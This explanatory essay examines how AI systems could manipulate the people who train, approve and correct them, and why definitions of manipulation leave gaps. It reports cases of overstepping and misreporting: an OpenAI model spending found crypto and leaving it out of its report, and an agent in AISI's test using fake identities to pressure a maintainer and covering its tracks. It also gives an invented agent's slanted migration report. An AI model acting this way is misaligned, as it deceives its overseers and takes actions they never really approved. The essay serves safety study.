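# Manipulation of human judgement by AI systems, and the difficulty of ruling out every manipulative method

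## Human judgement as the basis for training and correcting AI

An AI system manipulates a person when it changes what they believe, want or choose by subverting their judgement. This matters especially in AI safety because developers rely on human judgement to train AI systems, authorise their actions and correct them when they go wrong. A system that can manipulate the people who do this, its overseers, can get their approval whatever it does, so their approval is no longer evidence that it is behaving well. Researchers and companies have proposed many restrictions to prevent this, from lists of forbidden tactics to changes in the goals a system learns. Most of these rule out some methods of manipulation, but it is much harder to know whether any of them rules out every method.

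In an invented example, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer) manages a clinic's appointment records and proposes moving them to a cheaper database. The plan deletes the old backups before anyone has tested the new copies. A plain report would put this in its first lines. The agent's report opens with the money saved, mentions the deletion at step fourteen as "retires legacy snapshots", and closes with the date the supplier's discount ends. Every sentence in the report is true. The engineer in charge reads the first page, sees the date and approves the plan, but she would have refused it if she had been shown the plain version.

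When a user approves an agent's report on a planned migration, she gives the agent permission to run it. If the developer also uses such approvals as training data, the next version of the agent learns that reports written like that one get approved.

### Where people's judgement enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shapes much of how chatbots respond. People compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. The developer wants answers that are true and help the user, and uses the ratings as a measurable proxy. The proxy fails when people like an answer for the wrong reasons. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives training for user approval as an example of a wrongly specified goal, one that made models overly sycophantic, or too ready to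 flatter and agree.

After an AI system is trained, people approve or refuse its individual actions, often many times a day. Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that some of these approvals get little attention. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of the prompts that ask permission for a single command. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

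Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code. Nobody was manipulating them, and the dangerous command was shown in plain text. The results therefore reflect habit, and they show how weak an approval can be before any system tries to influence it. Users do look harder at some requests, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of single permissions. But the agent writes the plans in its own words, which gives it far more room to influence users through presentation.

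An overseer may approve every step an AI agent takes without ever approving the result. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, imagines a record that shows forty-seven approvals from a user but not where the operations lead. Often the overseer sees the whole only through the agent's own summary, which can leave things out. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model, unable to obtain tokens for a test, searched for wallets with publicly known recovery phrases and spent the tokens it found in one of them. The tokens had no monetary value. The model's final report omitted where they came from, and OpenAI discovered the episode three months later.

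Agents have also tried to win approval by deceit. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise in July 2026 when an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it cannot yet tell to what extent the agent thought the setting was fictional. Still, nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and it deceived the reviewer to finish its task.

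Correction and shutdown depend on human judgement too. Developers need to change a system's goal when they specified it wrongly, when the system learned it wrongly or when they have changed their minds. A system is corrigible if it accepts such changes. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out four requirements for such a system. It should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

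The second demand is included because almost any goal gives a system a reason to violate it. In the paper's simplest model, an agent acts once, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. A manipulative action is somewhat worse by the agent's own measure but makes a press less likely. Soares and colleagues prove that if the agent's goal assigns too low a score to shutting down, the manipulative action scores higher than the honest one. Raising the score does not solve the problem, because an agent that scores shutdown too highly gains by manipulating the programmers into pressing the button.

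Finally, ordinary users can misunderstand what they have consented to. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* (2026) describes how Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, was selling, and sent the buyer his pickup address. Robb had chosen "Always" in a permission prompt but thought the agent would still ask him about offers. Meta promised a clearer prompt. The prompt's wording evidently determined what Robb thought he was allowing, though there is no sign of manipulation.

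### Endorsement and legitimacy

Overseers need some way to distinguish approval that deserves trust from approval that an AI system has merely managed to obtain. In *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), the alignment researcher Abram Demski asks what could lead people to accept an AI system's word for good reason, rather than because the system is superhumanly persuasive.

He begins with endorsement, one agent's readiness to take over another's belief on learning what it is. Let P₁ be Alice's probabilities and P₂ Bob's, which Alice knows only in part. Alice endorses Bob about a statement x if

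P₁(x | P₂(x) ∈ [a, b]) ∈ [a, b].

The vertical bar means "given that". If Alice endorses Bob, then supposing that his probability for x is between a and b puts hers in that range too. For example, if she endorses him about the weather and supposes that he puts the chance of rain between 70 and 80 per cent, her own probability falls in that range, whatever it was before. The same condition applies to expected values and to decisions, where the test is whether Alice would copy Bob's best guess about what to do. She may endorse him on everything or on only one question.

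Endorsement describes whom people do trust, and they sometimes trust wrongly. Demski uses the word "legitimacy" for what people should endorse. He compares endorsement and legitimacy to utility and goodness, since any agent's preferences can be written as a utility function, whether or not they are good.

Because of the gap between the two, Demski would not have a system maximise endorsement. Such a system would learn to predict which outputs people endorse and then search for the one they endorse most, which he says would be "probably exploiting some illegitimate corner-case in our endorsement heuristics". The engineer at the clinic has sensible habits, such as reading the first page closely and taking deadlines seriously, that serve her well with honest reports. A search for whatever she is most likely to approve would arrive at reports that exploit those habits. Endorsement, like a rating,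 is a proxy, and Demski suggests that a system might at least quantilise it, which roughly means choosing among the good options without pushing for the very top.

Demski does not define legitimacy. He lists dozens of features that make reasoning more trustworthy, including valid logic, few and credible assumptions, survival of attempts to disprove it, and the absence of an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. Another feature is that nobody optimised the reasoning towards a chosen conclusion. The migration report fails that test although it contains no false statement. The list also includes whether many people find the reasoning convincing when it is explained to them, a test that a skilful manipulator could easily meet. No single feature on the list is therefore enough as a target, and Demski makes what he calls a pragmatic assumption that legitimacy is as complicated as human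 values. A reader of the post replied that people also hold conflicting notions of legitimacy, which could lead to outcomes that some of them would reject.

### What happens when a system trusts all feedback

A natural way to make a system correctable is to have it endorse its own future beliefs, including those that people will later train into it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle demands this of any rational agent. If Pₙ stands for the agent's beliefs now and Pₘ for its beliefs at a later time, the principle implies

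Pₙ(x) = Eₙ(Pₘ(x)),

so that present belief equals expected future belief. An agent that thinks it equally likely that tomorrow it will give x a probability of 0.8 or of 0.4 must give x a probability of 0.6 today. As a standard for people this is too strict. Demski would not defer to himself a year from now about what he ate for lunch yesterday, and nobody should defer to a future self who is drunk.

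An attractive consequence of the principle is that people can in effect correct an AI system before they have noticed its mistake. If the system can predict how its trainers will modify it, and they would predictably conclude on Wednesday that it ought to have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday.

However, the system can also influence what the trainers will conclude. The principle does not distinguish a belief that the trainers instilled after careful thought from one that they instilled because the system misled them. According to Demski, such a system treats all feedback as legitimate, so a plan that includes manipulating the trainers into approving of it looks to the system in advance like one that deserves approval.

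Some invented numbers for the clinic show the incentive. The overseers approve the migration with probability 0.3 after a plain report and 0.9 after a slanted one. Assume that their verdicts on the plain report are always right, and that after the slanted report they are as likely to approve a bad plan as a good one. Carrying out a good plan is worth 1, carrying out a bad plan is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The system may act only after approval, but it may also choose not to act.

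| Report | Chance of approval | Expected value to a system that trusts both verdicts | Expected value to a system that discounts the slanted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Slanted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The trusting system treats any approval as proof that the plan is good, so it values the slanted report at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and prefers it. But the plan has only a 0.3 chance of being good, so carrying it out is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to the clinic, and a 0.9 chance of approval makes the expected loss 0.36. The discounting system learns nothing from an approval won with a slanted report, so its estimate stays at 0.3. It does better to leave the plan alone, which makes the slanted report worth 0 to it. It has a reason to write the plain report, because only that report gets it a verdict it can use.

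This depends on the system recognising the slant. Let w be the probability it assigns to the slanted verdict being legitimate. If the plan is approved, the system then believes the plan is good with probability 0.3 + 0.7w, and the slanted report overtakes the plain one again once w exceeds about 0.52. For a kind of slant that the system never learned to count as slant, w is close to 1, and the system behaves exactly like the trusting system.

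Correcting a system's beliefs may be the wrong way to intervene. Demski had put forward the core of this approach in an earlier post, *Complete Feedback*. He argued that rewards alone can never rule out the hypothesis that manipulating people is a good way to earn reward, so trainers need an interface through which they can correct any part of the system, including that hypothesis. A commenter objected that corrigibility concerns desires, and that training for accurate beliefs may work around any edit that makes them less accurate. Demski replied that beliefs and desires are hard to separate, because a system whose predictions people act on is already influencing the world through them. The objection has some force against the worked example, which treats "the plan is good" as a belief even though it depends partly on what the clinic wants. But the incentive to manipulate remains, because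 a system that desires whatever its overseers will come to approve would still gain from the slanted report.

### The envelope of legitimacy

Demski's remedy is for a system to endorse its future beliefs selectively, according to how legitimate it estimates the process behind them to be. He describes an "envelope of legitimacy" containing the states of the world in which the system's feedback would still be legitimate. States outside it include those where the system has manipulated its trainers, or has seized the feedback mechanism and is approving of itself. When the system considers a plan that leads outside the envelope, it can foresee favourable feedback there, but it does not believe that feedback and so does not count it in the plan's favour. Inside the envelope, the system neither avoids feedback nor seeks it, and it accepts shutdown.

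People also have to keep to the envelope. Trainers who deliberately teach a system falsehoods corrupt the process too, and the arrangement works only if the system is right to expect that most of its feedback is legitimate. Demski lets the system resist correction when there are real signs of illegitimacy. This exception is risky because a system that mistakes an honest correction for a corrupt one will disregard it.

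Demski hopes that small errors in a system's grasp of legitimacy would shrink as people and the system worked on them together, much as Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, expected a sufficiently corrigible system to become more corrigible. Whether they would shrink depends on two questions he leaves open. The first is what counts as manipulating a human, and he offers no test to distinguish a slanted report from a merely well-written one. The second is whether legitimacy is fragile, so that a nearly correct notion of it could still go badly wrong. He thinks it certainly is along some dimensions: "Ruling out many methods of manipulating humans but missing some can easily be catastrophic."

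## What counts as manipulating a person

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on what makes them manipulation. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He has tried giving her reasons, and he is unwilling to use force. He could still exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty about hers, do her a small favour so that she feels obliged to him, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or sulk until she gives in. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common, because some trick Tonya and others only make refusing unpleasant.

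How people who build AI systems define manipulation affects which methods they look for and restrict. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares definitions to searchlights, which bring some things into view and leave others in the dark. Designers who think of manipulation as hidden influence will look for concealed techniques and may never examine open social pressure, in which case their restrictions won't cover it either.

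### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Many writers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means offering reasons that a person can weigh, whereas persuasion in general includes any attempt to change minds through communication. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines coercion as constraining someone's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. A robber with a gun can do this without confusing the victim. But plenty of influence that fits neither category still seems innocent, such as dressing smartly for a job interview.

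Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They give the example of someone who gets their partner to clean the house by falsely saying that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner reasons well, but from a false premise. Manipulation also includes playing on someone's guilt or desire, which can be done without causing any false belief.

Nudging, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, means deliberately arranging the setting of a choice to steer it while leaving every option available. For example, a cafeteria manager might put the healthier food at eye level. Susser and colleagues find this plausibly manipulative because it exploits a bias customers are unaware of, but they don't consider a nutrition label manipulative. Defenders of nudging answer that the manager has to put the food somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares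 this to a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but is still to blame if he uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

### Six test cases

The main accounts disagree about the following cases, all of them invented.

- **An unnoticed default.** A travel site ticks the insurance box in advance because its owner knows that most customers will not look. A customer pays for cover she never considered.
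- **Open emotional blackmail.** A man tells his sister that he will stop speaking to her unless she lends him money. She lends it.
- **A graphic health warning.** A ministry prints photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. A smoker who already knew the risks gives up.
- **A one-sided selection of true facts.** A human contractor writes the clinic's slanted migration report, and the engineer approves the plan.
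- **A content feed tuned for engagement.** A company trains a video app to maximise viewing time. The software learns that angry clips keep one user watching until two in the morning, which nobody at the company intended or knows about.
- **Flattery the listener sees through.** A car salesman praises a customer's taste to make her buy. She recognises the tactic and leaves.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Covertness separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. It also explains why people feel played when they discover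 that someone has manipulated them.

Many people who write about AI use some version of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding.

But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects examples from other philosophers. In one, a father who thinks New York is dangerous tells his adult daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. He openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of drunkenness, and eventually she does.

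Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt others have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. Once the target knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other fact, so strictly speaking the manipulator has only attempted manipulation. This explanation may fit the father, but not the rival, who never tried to hide anything.

Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on the victim's alertness. If the car customer happens to notice the flattery, then by this definition the salesman has not manipulated her, even though he did exactly what he would have done to a customer who missed it. And if noticing prevents manipulation, victims who could have noticed seem partly to blame. Requiring only that the manipulator try to hide the influence would answer this objection, but the definition would still not cover the rival.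 An AI system could easily exploit this gap. A chatbot could comply with a ban on hidden influence by telling the user it was about to make them feel guilty, and then doing so.

### Bypassing or subverting reason

Perhaps concealment matters only because it stops people from thinking. On an older and broader view, manipulation bypasses a person's rational deliberation or, as the philosopher Joseph Raz put it, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

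The definition then depends on what counts as bypassing reason. Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would bypass it completely. None of Irving's tactics does this, because Tonya thinks about her decision throughout. A strict reading that requires complete bypassing therefore excludes nearly all everyday manipulation. A looser reading would cover any non-rational influence on deliberation, but this includes the photographs of diseased lungs and a parent asking a child how she would feel if someone took her toy.

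One reply is to treat fitting emotions as part of reason. Fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, so a warning that produces it helps the smoker think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but notes that we still need to determine which emotional appeals are fitting, which is almost the question the definition was supposed to answer. Defining manipulation as influence that works by subverting a person's judgement has the same problem, because it correctly describes what is wrong with manipulation but doesn't provide a test for it.

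The philosopher Moti Gorin doubts that manipulation has to bypass reason. In his example, James will inherit a fortune when Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and thinks life without God would not be worth living, and James knows this. James gives Jacques what he takes to be good arguments against God's existence. Jacques follows them, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped.

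A defender of the account can answer that James does something wicked but not manipulative. That answer would not help an overseer much, because a rule against bypassing reason would still allow an AI agent to do what James did, offering her only good arguments, chosen for where they will lead her.

### Faulty states of mind

In Noggle's own account, which he first proposed in 1996, beliefs, desires and emotions can each fall short of an ideal. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something less important. A person acts manipulatively by trying to get someone into a faulty state of this kind. Iago, for example, uses insinuations and a planted handkerchief to lead Othello first to a false belief and then to a rage that overwhelms his love for Desdemona.

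This account explains the migration report better than the others. Everything on the first page is true and the engineer forms no false beliefs from it, but she focuses on the savings when she should focus on the backups. The account also doesn't count the health warning as manipulation, provided that the smoker's fear is in proportion to the danger.

Supporters of the view that manipulation means putting someone in a faulty mental state disagree about how to judge whether the state is faulty. Noggle goes by what the influencer thinks, so an honest zealot who spreads his own groundless fear is not manipulating anyone. Others go by whether the state really is faulty, which would make the zealot a manipulator. Anne Barnhill, who defends a similar account, finds ordinary usage inconsistent on this point. She adds the condition that the faulty state is typically not in the person's interest.

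The main objection is that open pressure can manipulate people without tricking them. In the blackmail case, the sister correctly believes that her brother will stop speaking to her, and her distress suits the situation. One possible reply extends the account to intentions, drawing on Michael Cholbi's observation that manipulators can wear people down until they form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. That covers a parent who buys a phone after a week of nagging, but not a sister who thinks it over calmly and decides that she would rather lose the money than her brother.

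### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discussed this kind of pressure in a 1986 book on informed consent. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver call it coercion rather than manipulation when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist.

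Pressure is not a complete definition of manipulation, because the travel site manipulates customers who can untick the insurance box without penalty. Most proponents of the definition accept this and claim only that pressure is enough for manipulation, not that all manipulation involves it. Joel Rudinow had already combined the two kinds in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

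An either-or definition covers more cases, but it gives no reason why its parts belong together, so it doesn't help people judge a new method that resembles neither. Felicia Ackerman suspects that nothing unites the cases. She thinks people associate the word "manipulation" with a cluster of features, including deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, none of which is necessary or sufficient. If she is right, people can't check a new method against a common principle and will have to judge it by its resemblance to familiar ones.

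### Indifference to reasons

Klenk looks for the common feature in the manipulator's attitude. On his account, someone acts manipulatively towards a person if they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method reveals to the person any reasons for it. In other words, they would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no reasons. This covers trickery and pressure, and it also covers Gorin's James if he would have used bad arguments just as readily as good ones.

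A parent may know that a child has excellent reasons to go to bed and still use whatever method gets her there fastest, without caring whether it reveals those reasons to her. Klenk counts this as manipulation, though he suspects that it is often permissible. He originally called the attitude carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because people had pictured someone lazy, while a typical schemer plans with great care.

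Klenk's account may be too broad. It can count coercion as a form of manipulation, which would make a robber with a gun a manipulator. Klenk accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition and can distinguish coercion by its use of force. But the breadth would cause problems if the account were used to prohibit manipulation. A nurse who tells a joke to calm a patient before an injection is not trying to reveal reasons for being calm, and few people would want an AI system to avoid doing the same.

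Klenk's account also covers only what the manipulator does, and he says it needs a companion account of what it is to be manipulated. An overseer needs both accounts, because she may want to know what the system was trying to do and also needs to know whether her own approval can still be trusted.

### How the accounts judge the cases

Most of the verdicts below come from applying the proponents' stated conditions rather than from the proponents themselves, and some could reasonably go the other way.

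| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Faulty state of mind | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed default | Probably | Yes | Yes, through attention | No | Yes |
| Open emotional blackmail | No | Loose reading only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Graphic health warning | No | Loose reading only | No, if the fear is fitting | No | Depends on why the ministry chose it |
| One-sided true facts | Yes | Loose reading only | Yes, through attention | No | Yes |
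| Feed tuned for engagement | No, without intention | Loose reading only | No, without an attempt | No | Unclear |
| Flattery the listener sees through | Attempt only | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The default is only probably a case of hidden influence, because the ticked box is in plain view and Susser and colleagues require an influence that the person could not easily discover. But they call the cafeteria nudge plausibly manipulative even though the shelf is also in plain view. In both cases, people miss how the arrangement affects their choice.

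The accounts differ on the flattery case because some define manipulation by the action and others by its result. For Noggle and Klenk, the salesman acts manipulatively even though the customer leaves. On the bypassing account, he has not manipulated her, because her reasoning was never disturbed. Researchers testing an AI system must likewise choose whether to count its attempts at manipulation or the people whose minds it changes.

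### Manipulation that nobody intends

The feed does not clearly count as manipulation under any account in the table. Most accounts describe someone who intends, attempts or aims at something, and the company can truthfully say that it aimed only at longer viewing. Intention is also a common requirement in work on AI. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists three components of manipulation: an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to change it, and the manipulator's belief that they could deny it.

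One response is to look for intention in the AI system itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes a test under which a system intends a result if it has other actions available, can recognise when the result occurs, predicts that its action will lead to the result, and benefits from it. An outsider can often check whether the system had alternatives, but finding out what it predicts is much harder.

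A definition of manipulation can also require something weaker than intention. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a philosophy blog post that considers recommender systems and generative AI, focuses on influence that is not accidental. The feed meets this condition because training selected the angry clips for their effect on viewing time.

Klenk's account could be adapted in the same way. The feed's training rewards clips that keep people watching, whether or not the clips show them a reason to watch, so the feed is indifferent to reasons even though it has no attitudes. But a chatbot trained on users' ratings is indifferent in this sense too, because good reasons count in its training only so far as they raise the ratings. The adapted definition would therefore make nearly every such chatbot manipulative, and people could not use it to tell which of a chatbot's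 answers they should worry about.

#### Benefit to the system

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, replace intention with benefit. They were writing at DeepMind about systems that act only by producing text. Under their definition, such a system's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and if the response has at least one of three causes:

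- the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it says.

The causes come from the philosophical accounts above and are joined by "or", as in Rudinow's definition. The benefit condition is new. It is often hard to say what benefits a human manipulator, but developers usually know what a system's training rewards and can check whether the person's response increases it. The benefit condition also separates manipulation from error. If a chatbot frightens a user and gains nothing by it, the developers have a fault to fix, but changing what they reward may not fix it.

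Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too wide. It can include helpful health warnings, stories that play on people's emotions and jokes that rely on a brief false belief. For safety, they would still rather know about all of these. Klenk objects that such a wide definition obscures what manipulation is and imposes too many requirements on designers.

Which side is right depends on what the definition is for. People who use it to pick out conversations for review can tolerate false alarms, because a reviewer can dismiss the jokes. If developers penalize whatever it flags during training, the system will learn to stop joking, and perhaps to stop warning people about real dangers.

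#### Acting as if pursuing an incentive

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort earlier definitions along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. They count a system as having intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, regardless of what happens inside it. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the specific ways the system is trying to change them.

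The definition does not include harm. Making organ donation the default may manipulate people for a good purpose. Any measure of harm also requires a view about which changes in belief are bad. Comparing people with how they were before does not avoid this, since people change anyway, often for the better. For example, a news service that corrects someone's mistaken belief changes that person without harming them.

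An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A partly trained system may have the incentive but not yet have learned how to manipulate. An untrained system with random parameters has no training objective and therefore no incentive, but it would still seem manipulative if it happened to shift people's beliefs covertly and reliably while showing signs of reasoning about their minds.

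For this reason, the paper's first version defines a system as manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change a person intentionally and covertly. An observer can then judge the behaviour without settling what the system's actual goals are. Carroll and colleagues count even a lookup table, which only matches stored responses to situations, as manipulative if it covertly influences everyone it interacts with in many different settings. They think it probably is not manipulative if it influences one person in one setting and otherwise acts at random.

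They need this distinction because "as if" could otherwise apply to anything. For any behaviour x, there is an objective f with

f(x) = 1, and f(y) = 0 for every other behaviour y.

An objective can be made up to fit any behaviour by defining it as behaving in that way. To exclude such objectives, Carroll and colleagues suggest counting only those that describe the behaviour compactly. If a lookup table's responses keep all its users watching, "keep people watching" is a short description of its behaviour, so that objective counts. An objective for a table that influences one person once would be about as long as a full record of the table's behaviour, so it would not count.

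This works well for manipulation that forms a pattern. It works less well when a system behaves honestly for months and then misleads one overseer about one important authorisation, because a single event gives an observer little to compress. The observer could still identify a compact objective by looking inside the system and finding that it had planned the deception, but that requires evidence beyond the system's behaviour.

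### What the machine definitions leave out

Now suppose an AI system does the influencing in each of the six cases, and its training rewards it for getting the response it seeks.

| Case | Kenton and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed default | Yes, if a person can "register" an option without noticing it | Yes |
| Open emotional blackmail | Yes, as pressure | No, because it is open |
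| Graphic health warning | Yes, if it bypasses deliberation | No, because it is open |
| One-sided true facts | Yes | Yes, if the reader cannot see how the selection steers her |
| Feed tuned for engagement | Yes, if the definition extends beyond language | Yes |
| Flattery the listener sees through | No, because she does not respond | At most an attempt |

Both definitions cover the feed, which the philosophical accounts struggled with, but they disagree about open influence. Carroll and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it, and coerced if they refuse but are influenced anyway. A restriction based on their definition would therefore let an AI agent tell its overseer that it will stop helping with her other work until she approves its plan. Developers would have to forbid coercion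 separately to prevent this.

Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues suggest testing how well people understand a system, since a system seems less able to act covertly on people who know how it works. But understanding does not always protect them. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans for children. As she nears thirty, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but accepts that it can sometimes mislead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, and as only "often" covert. This description could include Zaire's case, but applying it requires deciding what counts as a vulnerability.

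Kenton and colleagues' definition has its own gap because of the benefit condition. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of guilt trips and false urgency, and they can reproduce these tactics through imitation alone. If a user's response to a guilt trip does nothing for the model's objective, the guilt trip counts as an error under the definition rather than as manipulation, even though the user feels just as guilty. A restriction that covered only behaviour that benefits the system would not prevent this.

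Neither definition clearly covers influence that changes a person's situation without acting on her mind. In one of Rudinow's examples, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward deceives a police officer into believing he is suicidal. The psychiatrist on duty is not fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has manoeuvred her into a decision she knows is wrong. An AI agent could do something similar by arranging for a company's rules to require an approval. The overseer who signed it would hold no false belief, and the pressure on her would come from the rules rather than the agent. Defining manipulation as the subversion of judgement also excludes this case, because her judgement remains sound.

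Defining manipulation as any intentional influence on people could close all these gaps. Carroll and colleagues see a case for this where the stakes are high. But they point out that a program that chooses the order of maths exercises is meant to change what students believe, and would be useless if it could not.

An AI system may also influence people in ways that no one knows how to describe. The accounts above all refer to things people recognise in themselves, such as beliefs, emotions, attention and reasons. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI system may represent the world in different terms, much as scientific discoveries have changed the terms people use. Such a system could influence a part of someone's mental state that nobody yet has a concept for. People checking for false beliefs or unsuitable emotions would not know to look for this influence.

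## Whether explanation can be separated from manipulation

All the definitions compared so far assume that manipulation differs from honest explanation, even if the boundary is unclear. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, came to doubt this. He suspects that nobody can usefully define manipulation without drawing on a good deal of what people value. If he is right, developers can't write a restriction on manipulation first and leave values for later.

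### Why a good explainer resembles a manipulator

Armstrong first gives two reasons an AI system might have for influencing people. It may need them to do something before it can reach its goals, or its goals may include their states of mind. Any friendly system would have the second reason, since it would at least want people to be happy rather than miserable. Only a system indifferent to what people do and feel would have neither. Even a friendly system would therefore have a reason to manipulate people, so developers have to forbid manipulation while still allowing the system to explain things.

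A well-meaning system that knows far more than the person it is talking to will simplify when it explains something important. It will leave out irrelevant details and some that are arguably relevant, stress what helps the person follow, and play down what would only confuse her. A clever manipulator does the same. At the clinic, a complete record of the migration might run to thousands of commands, which the engineer has no time to read. Even the plain report, with the deleted backups in its first lines, is selective, and the agent writing it can foresee that she will probably refuse.

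Requiring the system to tell the truth does not help, because every sentence in the slanted report is true. Requiring it to tell the whole truth does not help either, because the system can still choose the order of the facts.

Explanation might instead be defined by its result, as whatever gives the listener a better understanding of the situation. Armstrong sees two difficulties with this. Understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding a system for improving it means rewarding it for producing a particular state in someone's mind, which is close to what the restriction was meant to discourage. People normally judge manipulation by the means someone uses, but this test looks only at the outcome, so an agent that frightened the engineer into memorising the migration plan would do well on it.

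A reader asked whether this made every teacher a manipulator. Armstrong replied that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that people have to use some of their own values to decide who is right. He also thinks a better understanding of the world tends to change what people care about, making them more individualist and less respectful of tradition. He welcomes those changes but understands why others object.

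He thinks developers can still forbid extreme practices, and that a system whose values are close to ours has less reason to manipulate us. Together, perhaps with some physical limits on the system, these might make serious manipulation very unlikely. This assurance is weaker than the one a definition would give, because it depends on the system's values already being roughly right.

### True information that leads to a worse choice

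Better understanding may not even be enough to rule out manipulation. Another reader gave Armstrong an example in which someone learns only true things, ends up with more accurate beliefs, and makes a worse decision because of them. She must choose between two options with uncertain rewards, and at first she overestimates both but ranks them correctly.

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
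| Her estimate at the start | 1 | 2 |
| True average reward | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Her estimate after seeing plenty of data on the second | 1 | about 2/3 |

At first she prefers the second option, which is in fact better. Someone then shows her genuine results from the second option and nothing about the first. Her estimate of the second falls to about 2/3, below her estimate of 1 for the first, so she switches. She gets 1/2 on average instead of 2/3, a loss of 1/6.

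It doesn't take much data. Assume that a single result is as uncertain as her starting estimate, so that she gives the two equal weight. After n results that average 2/3, her estimate of the second option is

(2 + 2n/3) / (n + 1),

which drops below 1 once n is greater than 3. Four honest results are enough to change her mind.

Her understanding has improved greatly by one natural measure, the total error in her estimates of the two options, which fell from 11/6 to about 1/2. An examiner who asked her what each option was worth would see this improvement. Asking her which option was better would reveal that she now gets this wrong, but only to an examiner who already knew the answer, and an overseer who already knew which plan was better would not need the system's explanation.

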